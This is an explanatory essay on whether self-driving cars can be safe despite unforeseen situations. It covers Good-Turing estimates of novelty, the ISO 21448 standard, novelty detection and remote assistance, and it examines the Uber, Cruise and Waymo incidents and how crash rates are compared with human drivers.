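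The first part of the argument is probably right. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) also says that a new type of scenario can always be found. But even an endless list of hazards can have a low combined frequency. Suppose the most common unforeseen hazard occurs once in 20 million miles, the next once in 40 million, the next once in 80 million, and so on without end. Together they occur once in 10 million miles. Koopman's list of 100,000 surprises is finite, but its combined frequency is ten times as high.

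Marcus's argument is therefore a reason not to prepare a car by listing everything it might meet, but it provides little evidence about the crash rate. Marcus also acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016. As developers solve the more common problems, those that remain tend to be rarer. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes also limits how much harm new situations can have caused so far.

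Koopman accepts the distinction, writing that "the safety question was never about catching them all." The question is whether developers can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. Koopman thinks they are easily a decade away from doing so, if they can do it at all.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Developers can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule is

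chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because an observation whose type occurs just once in the collection would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. The share of such observations is therefore a fair guide to the chance that the next one will be of a new type.

The rule can distinguish between Koopman's two worlds. A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in each. In the world with 100 kinds, almost none appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be new is close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so the estimated chance is 99%. A company with good records could therefore find out that it faced a heavy tail without knowing what was in it.

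Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and its engineers log 2,000 events in which something unusual required a response. They sort the events into types and find 150 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is 150 / 2,000, or 7.5%. The fleet should meet a new type about once every 67,000 miles (10 million / 150).

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

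- **The next miles resemble the last ones.** Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate past experience.
- **The events are independent.** Fifty cars held up by the same parade count as one observation, not fifty.
- **The engineers logged every event.** If a car failed to notice something and happened to miss it, there may be no entry.
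- **The types are the right size.** The more finely the engineers describe the events, the more types will occur only once.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with types in recordings of highway traffic, where the amount of data needed to complete a catalog depends on how many categories the catalog has. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a practical answer in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A developer can count a failure as new if no fix made so far would have prevented it.

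Li and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure that remains valid whenever the developer stops testing. Without it, a developer who checks the estimate every day and stops when it first looks low enough is likely to stop when the estimate is too low by chance. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, but the mathematics would be the same for cars. They also prove that, with a fixed system and fixed conditions, the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and approaches zero. Nobody can say in advance how long that will take, because a heavy enough tail could keep the chance high through any given length of testing.

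Data from simulated driving shows that a car can rarely meet a new situation even when many possible situations remain unseen. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, sorted 113,767 short stretches of city driving by features such as road type, weather and traffic. Of about 5,000 possible combinations, 3,702 (74%) never occurred. Only about 1,300 did, so at most 1,300 occurred exactly once. By the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next stretch would be a new combination was therefore at most about 1.2%.

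That limit is rough, because Schallau and colleagues analyzed each simulated run from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, so the stretches weren't independent. It is also higher than it sounds. The stretches lasted 35 seconds on average, so a car could meet a new combination as often as every 50 minutes. Most would be harmless, though. For example, one of the missing combinations was a stop sign in heavy traffic.

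A learned driving model may need more than one example of a situation to handle it well. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing approach to situations that appear in the data fewer than some minimum number of times. This gives a higher and probably more realistic estimate of how often the model will be poorly prepared.

### How the safety standard sorts scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers situations that a car's design can't cope with even though nothing has broken. The standard places every scenario in one of four areas, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024). A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave dangerously. The examples here are illustrations and don't come from the standard.

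| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a crosswalk | A stopped car that, as the developers know, the radar may miss at high speed |
| **Unknown** | A pedestrian on a pogo stick, if the car keeps its distance | An object that nobody thought of and the sensors don't detect |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas by identifying unknown hazards and then changing the design to make them safe, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes.

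The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. The unknown hazardous area could be endless, as Marcus says, and still contain little risk. The standard requires developers to show through statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, but it doesn't require them to eliminate those scenarios. In this respect it is consistent with the argument from average risk.

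The SOTIF standard leaves developers to estimate how many hazardous scenarios there are and how likely they are. It lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give either figure, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, meaning that many rare hazards together make up much of the risk, it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown ones, even when all the evidence from known hazards looks good.

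In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee, two engineers at the car supplier Bosch, doubt that features built into the car can help much with unknown unknowns, since developers can build in only what they know. They expect more from watching cars in service and correcting the design. But the first car to meet a new hazard still has to deal with it before the design is corrected.

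### Avoiding an object without understanding it

The first car's chances are better than this suggests because, as with the pogo stick, it can avoid an object without recognizing it. At 25 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 meters, whether the object ahead is a sofa or a kangaroo. At 67 mph, it needs about 90 meters. At either speed, the car must detect that something solid is in its path while the object is still at least its stopping distance away.

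Koopman's 2018 slides use this idea in a combined system whose safety layer is a simple conventional program. To keep the program simple, engineers describe only some of the safe states, and the layer triggers a safety response in any other state. The car will sometimes stop when it doesn't need to, but the layer doesn't need a list of dangers.

The slides show no comparable solution for perception. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

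Even when the car detects everything, some situations also require it to understand what it detects. A car that avoids every solid object may still drive past a construction worker's stop sign into oncoming traffic. Recognizing a child helps the car predict that the child may run.

### Noticing that something is new

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that self-driving cars will need a way to detect surprises, because testing can't find them all. One method of novelty detection measures how far a scene is from the training data in the model's internal representation, and raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold.

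The threshold is hard to set because new situations are so rare. At an average of 20 mph, the invented fleet's 10 million miles take 500,000 hours, or 60 million half-minute scenes. About 150 of these contain something new. The table compares two settings of an imaginary detector.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new scenes it catches | 95% | 60% |
| Share of ordinary scenes that set it off | 1% | 0.1% |
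| False alarms in 10 million miles | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Driving time between false alarms | 50 minutes | 8.3 hours |

The sensitive setting produces more than 4,000 false alarms for every real one, although it wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary scenes. If the car stopped in the road at every alarm, passengers would soon quit using it.

Some new situations set off no alarm at any reasonable setting. The two stop-sign scenes both contain a person, a pole and a sign, all of them familiar, and differ only in how these are arranged. A damp road falls between the dry and wet roads in the training data, and a model may arbitrarily treat it as either. Machine-learning systems also tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar cases, according to *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, so a car's confidence may be highest when it should request help.

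### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down reduces the danger from a real hazard, and little is lost if the alarm was false. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, slowing from 30 to 15 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 22 meters to 7. A collision at 15 mph also has a quarter of the energy of one at 30. Koopman describes people doing much the same when a scene feels wrong, reducing their exposure to gain time to think.

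*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) describes a way to calculate how much a car should slow down when something blocks its view. For a given position and speed, a program simulates the next stretch of driving many times. The simulated car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes as hard as it can. The share of runs without a collision is the estimated probability of safety. Repeating this for other speeds and positions shows where the car should already be going slowly. The method can be used without detecting whether anyone is behind a parked van, but it needs a model of how pedestrians are likely to appear, so it works best for hazards that the developers have thought of.

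If slowing isn't enough, the car usually stops. Stopping makes sense on a quiet street, but a car that stops on a highway may cause a rear-end collision, and one that stops on a railroad crossing is in more danger than before. Even a shadow can trigger phantom braking, according to IEEE Spectrum. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that developers should also have to provide an acceptably safe response for when an unforeseen event, such as a flood, suddenly forces a car out of its operating domain.

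### Asking a person

A car that has stopped, or is unsure what to do, can ask a remote assistant. Companies often describe this as optional advice, but Koopman considers the assistants essential to safety, since they decide such things as whether a traffic light is red. Today's robotaxi service is in this view a combination of computer and human driving, and four things have to go right:

1. The car must recognize that it needs help.
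2. The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A person lying in the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and some companies may not let assistants move the car.
4. The assistant must be right. If the assistant wrongly says that a light is green, the car can't be expected to know better.

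Remote assistance weakens one form of the skeptic's claim, because the software does not have to resolve every strange situation itself. But it also means that the people who helped deserve part of the credit for a good crash record. And an assistant who needs tens of seconds to respond can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away. The car must first reach a safe state on its own, which depends on detection and braking.

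The number of assistants needed depends on how often the cars call for help. If 1,000 cars used the sensitive setting and called at every alarm, they would make about 1,200 calls an hour. At one minute per call, that would keep 20 assistants busy, compared with two for the strict setting. These figures are averages, and Koopman says companies should also plan for surges. If a power outage made 600 cars call at once, 20 assistants would need half an hour to answer them all.

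### What caution costs

A company can reduce staffing and delays by choosing the strict setting, but its cars will miss more new situations. Suppose a car crashes in one of every 1,000 new situations it notices and one of every 50 it misses. Out of 1,000 new situations, the sensitive setting leads to about 2 crashes and the strict one to about 8.6. The fleet meets a new situation every 67,000 miles, and American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 515,000 miles. That makes *fk* about 0.015 with the sensitive setting and 0.066 with the strict one, so either car could easily be safer than people overall.

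The result is much worse if unnoticed situations are more dangerous. If one in four of them ended in a crash, *fk* would be about 0.1 with the sensitive setting and 0.78 with the strict one. A car with the strict setting would then have to be almost five times as safe as human drivers in all other conditions to match their overall safety.

Developers could lower these numbers by making the car stop at the slightest uncertainty, but the car would then be of little use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the aim of ISO 21448 is to reduce unsafe situations while keeping the system reasonably available. Crashes per mile don't measure the loss of availability, because a car that blocks a street for half an hour adds no crashes or miles to the count.

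## Failures nobody planned for

Investigators and regulators have documented some failures of self-driving cars in enough detail to check the argument from average risk against them. Four are especially useful: one from Uber, one from Cruise, and two from Waymo. In each, we can see what the software assumed, whether its developers could have foreseen the situation, and what the company changed afterward. We can't use them to estimate how often cars fail, because famous failures aren't a representative sample.

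### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The skeptic's example in 2020 was the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was about ten at night, but the road was dry and the street lights were on, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A human operator sat behind the wheel while the software drove.

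The timeline below combines the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News with details from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The sensors detected Herzberg. From then on, the software kept changing its label for her. |
| 1.5 s | She was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. |
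| 1.2 s | The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, dropped its plan and recognized an emergency. The car was doing 40 mph. |
| 0.2 s | An alert told the operator that the car was slowing down. |

Each time the software relabeled her, switching among categories such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

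At first the car had enough room to stop. At 40 mph it would cover about 100 meters in 5.6 seconds, and it could have stopped in 36 meters, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s². By the time the software recognized the emergency, about 21 meters were left. Braking at the same rate from that moment would have cut the car's speed at impact to about 18 mph and its kinetic energy to about a fifth. But Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise the car would slow gently and leave the rest to the operator. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

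The operator was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the condition was easy to foresee, whether Uber's developers overlooked it or left it for later. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is weak evidence about how the car would have handled the next unforeseen situation, because Uber's engineers had already studied this crash. The crash supports the skeptic's view of the cars of that time, but the situation was ordinary, and the car could have avoided Herzberg, whatever it classified her as, if it had tracked her movement.

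### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, about one car length behind. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then drove toward the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay where they were after others. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, gave a second-by-second account of the technical errors that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024).

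People are rarely thrown from one car into the path of another, and a human driver might well have hit her too. The dragging is harder to excuse, because any collision with a pedestrian can leave someone under the car. Developers could have foreseen that situation even if they had never imagined how it would come about. Most people who had just hit someone would look before moving the car, although the driver who hit her first drove away.

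Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended its permits to operate without drivers on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

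### Waymo and the school buses, from 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In the fall of 2025, the two features began to conflict.

In 2025, Waymo reported a software fault to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). A version released on August 20 and widely deployed in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

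School buses are an expected condition, and both features had existed before the update. Waymo's developers didn't foresee how the features would interact once another part of the software changed. Testing every new version against ordinary school bus stops might have revealed the problem, though catalogs of strange road scenes wouldn't have helped.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. The car had no safety operator. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

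Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company installed a fix on every affected car between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts and said the new software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

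The violations continued. By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, as Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one from January 12:

1. On a clear, dry morning, a bus on a road with two lanes each way stopped to pick up students. It had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.
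2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human driver passed the bus.
6. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No."
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

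The software had stopped correctly and requested help, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. The November fix stopped the cars from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over the duty to wait, but it couldn't prevent the person's mistake, so the same kind of violation had at least two causes.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which makes Waymo's claim to do better than people plausible, but one morning on one street is too little data to establish a rate. Testing the claim requires the number of violations per stopped school bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same places. According to the recall report, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the report gives no figures.

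In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had found happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The problem continued, but the fix may still have helped, because the period after it was longer. If the cars had 10 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 15 in the 16 weeks after, most would have come afterward, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.9.

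NHTSA has withheld the real total of Waymo school bus incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes summer vacation and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The NTSB is still investigating.

A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, but no school bus was involved. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Every developer expects this kind of hazard. Nobody has reported an injury from the school bus fault, which is much stranger.

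### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

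This time the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes, adding to the jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing the following March that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars nationwide.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times, a number the company at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some of them stalled more than once, though some reports took the figure to mean more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which is at least four crossings for each stoppage, even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal.

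That wasn't a disaster as a test of driving skill, but it was much worse for the emergency services. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The county's transportation authority counted at least three (SFCTA, 2026). One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

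Safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for deciding who should fix the problem, but less for judging safety, because cars that need remote assistants depend on having enough of them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals but had not prepared for so many cars to encounter them in one evening.

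Smith also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does. This can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. To avoid this, the company has to manage its stalled cars as a group.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, although at the hearing it wouldn't say by how much. From July 2026, a California law required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

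### When the fallback does the damage

In all four cases, something developers had added for safety or courtesy contributed to the failure. Cruise's car dragged the woman because it was pulling over to clear the road. Waymo's cars passed school buses to get out of the buses' way, and blocked San Francisco's streets while waiting for permission to go. Uber's software relied on an operator who wasn't watching. The chance of harm in an unforeseen condition therefore includes the chance that the fallback causes harm, as well as the chance that harm occurs when no fallback begins.

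That doesn't show that pulling over was a bad fallback on average. Suppose a fleet has a million minor collisions. If the cars always stay where they are, other traffic hits one in 500 of them again, causing 2,000 second crashes. If they always pull over, only one in 5,000 is hit again, causing 200 second crashes, but one collision in 10,000 leaves a person under the car, so the cars drag 100 people. Pulling over therefore leads to 300 harmful events instead of 2,000. It is still the worse policy if dragging someone does more than 18 times the harm of an average second crash, which it easily could.

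These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that usually helps can be wrong overall. The best policy would be to pull over only when the car can tell that nobody is underneath, and its value depends on how well the sensors can detect a person there. Cruise's cars could not do this reliably, so staying put was the sensible correction, although it meant more cars stopped in traffic.

A Level 4 car has to reach a low-risk state by itself, so a car that stops to wait for help may not qualify. According to Smith, Level 3 is arguably the more accurate description if the car pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for remote assistance. On this view, many of the stalled cars in San Francisco had not completed the fallback that Level 4 requires.

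### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently of one another, while cars running the same software share its faults. Sharing faults leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes it possible for many cars to fail at once.

In two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 cars, every car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. Failures in the first fleet are independent, while in the second a single event triggers the same fault in every car. Both fleets average one failure a day, but the first has ten or more failures on only about one day in 9 million. The second has 1,000 failures on one day in 1,000, on average, and none on the other days.

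The argument from average risk is unaffected if each failure does the same harm whenever it happens, but the power cut shows why failures may do more harm when they happen together. A city can tow one stalled car a day for 1,000 days without much trouble. If 1,000 cars stall in one evening, they all need the same assistants, tow trucks and lanes, and may hold up an ambulance. The average harm can then rise even though the average number of failures stays the same.

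Shared faults also make a clean record less reassuring. The second fleet has about a 48% chance of going two years without a failure, while the first would have around 730 failures in that time. If it did, someone looking only at those two years would conclude that the second fleet was far safer, although both average the same number of failures in the long run.

Cars running the same software fail together only if they meet the trigger at about the same time. Waymo's school bus fault was in every car, but the cars met different buses on different days, so the violations were spread over weeks. In the power cut, hundreds of cars in one city met the same trigger within hours and then relied on the same small staff. An update can also introduce a fault that no earlier driving could have exposed. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the release that caused the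 school bus problem.

Human drivers can also fail at the same time. Fog affects everyone on a highway, and the blacked-out signals in San Francisco caused gridlock among human drivers too. But no event would make thousands of experienced drivers in several cities start misjudging school buses in the same month.

### How well a correction works

When one human driver learns from a mistake, other drivers don't, but a company whose cars share software can correct all of them. Waymo's school bus recall was for a software update that the company had installed on all its cars more than three weeks before filing.

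The first known violation caused by the school bus fault was on September 22, 2025, and the fix reached the last affected car on November 17, eight weeks later. No campaign to change human driving habits could work that quickly. But the fix addressed only the cause engineers had found. If Waymo is right that the citations ended in March, the whole problem took about six months to bring under control, which is the better measure of how quickly a fleet's mistakes can be corrected.

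Releasing software gradually should limit the damage from a new fault, but it didn't reveal this one early. The faulty version took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first violation Waymo knows of came after that.

Fixing faults quickly matters more as a fleet grows. Suppose a new fault causes one incident per million miles, and engineers need five incidents to notice it and six more weeks to fix it. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will have 17 incidents before the fix. A fleet five times as large will notice the fault sooner but have 65 incidents. If each fleet gets one such fault a year, the larger one has fewer incidents per million miles (0.13 compared with 0.16), but the public sees nearly four times as many in total.

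Waymo has had no immediate software fix for some faults, so it has limited the conditions in which its cars drive. In May 2026 it filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall followed in June because its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA.

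Two more recalls followed in November, days after California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 driverless Waymo cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

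| Problem | Recall filed | First response | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | Software fix on all cars | Incidents continued, and NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| Driving into flooded lanes | May 2026 | Tighter weather limits and changes to maps | Final fix still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones | June 2026 | Limits on freeway driving | Final fix still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
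| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | No freeway driving | Final fix in development |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | Software update, according to one report | Too recent to judge |

In the freeway cases, as in the school bus case, a similar problem came back within months. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The California DMV said that three cars had separately driven into construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Roadworks and police are expected conditions,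 so this is a known weakness that Waymo has found hard to fix.

Keeping cars off freeways works immediately for every car, even before engineers understand the fault. This approach only works for conditions that a company can keep its cars away from. Waymo can close freeways to its fleet with a single instruction, but it can't run a taxi service on city streets and avoid every school bus, or know in advance when the power will fail.

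## How to compare a car's crashes with people's

Recalls and investigations show how a car can fail, but the argument from average risk depends on how often it crashes compared with people. That comparison requires crash counts and miles driven for both the cars and human drivers. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), incident reports alone are only a form of surveillance. Dividing crashes by miles gives stronger evidence, but the comparison is valid only if researchers also choose appropriate crashes, roads and human drivers to count. A bad choice can reverse the result.

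### What companies and drivers report

Since 2021, a NHTSA Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated driving systems. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact that caused damage. IIHS points out that a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even those crashes, partly to protect their insurance premiums. About half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported.

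This difference alone can make a car look better or worse than people. Teoh and colleagues started with 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's crash rate looked 83% higher. After the researchers removed crashes that people would not normally report, 64 remained, and Waymo's rate looked 68% lower than the human rate.

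NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order on June 16, 2025. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists a new $1,000 damage threshold among the changes, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash. NHTSA says companies must still report any crash in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is struck.

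The threshold exempts only some minor crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a company need not report a crash in which another vehicle hits its car, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes no other serious consequence. Companies apparently must still report minor crashes in which their car hits something or no other vehicle is involved. If so, crashes in which the automated car hits something will make up a larger share of reports even if its driving stays the same. A drop in total reports after June 2025 is also weak evidence of improved safety.

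### Correcting for unreported crashes

Waymo scales up the human crash figures because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Each reported crash therefore counts as about 1.47 crashes, which gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports would be 74% instead of 82%.

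The correction is larger and less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal research. Correcting for the first figure multiplies the human rate by 2.5, and correcting for the second multiplies it by 3.3. Both figures are national estimates, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

Teoh and colleagues instead filtered the companies' reports. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes, maybe or no, and counted the maybes along with the yeses, which made the cars look worse. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they kept, 39 were maybes. Without those, the reduction would have been 88%.

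They could also have excluded too many crashes. Of all the automated-car crashes they considered not reportable, 16% had some police involvement. If the same were true of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded, and all the crashes with police involvement should have been counted, the reduction would shrink to about 44%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because police may get involved in a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore if the car were an ordinary one. The cars do better than human drivers in every version of the comparison, but how much better depends heavily on how researchers handle minor crashes.

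A third approach uses only crashes serious enough that they are usually recorded for both self-driving cars and human drivers, such as those in which an airbag deploys. This leaves fewer crashes to compare, but it needs less guesswork and excludes the many trivial contacts in the companies' reports. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for these studies, cites an early Waymo analysis in which 48% of the crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

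### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The two crash rates must also use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's records resemble a single driver's, because they include every crash involving one of its cars but only its own cars' miles. The human rate should therefore be the number of vehicles in crashes divided by the miles driven by all vehicles.

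In 2022, police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it should. Researchers can easily make this mistake because official summaries often list crashes rather than vehicles.

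### Which roads and cities

A system can also look safer just by driving on safer roads. Suppose people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million in cities, and drive half their miles on each. A system that crashes at the same rates but drives 95% of its miles on highways would average 1.15 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 for people.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Crashes per million miles |
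|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 |
| Driving system | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 |

The system looks 54% safer than people even though it is no safer on any kind of road. An equally skilled robotaxi that drove only in cities would have a crash rate of 4 and look 60% more dangerous than people. Researchers can fix this by comparing each kind of road separately or by weighting the human rates to match the system's mix of miles, which would make the overall human rate 1.15 as well. The skeptic of 2020 had this problem in mind when objecting to Tesla's Autopilot figures.

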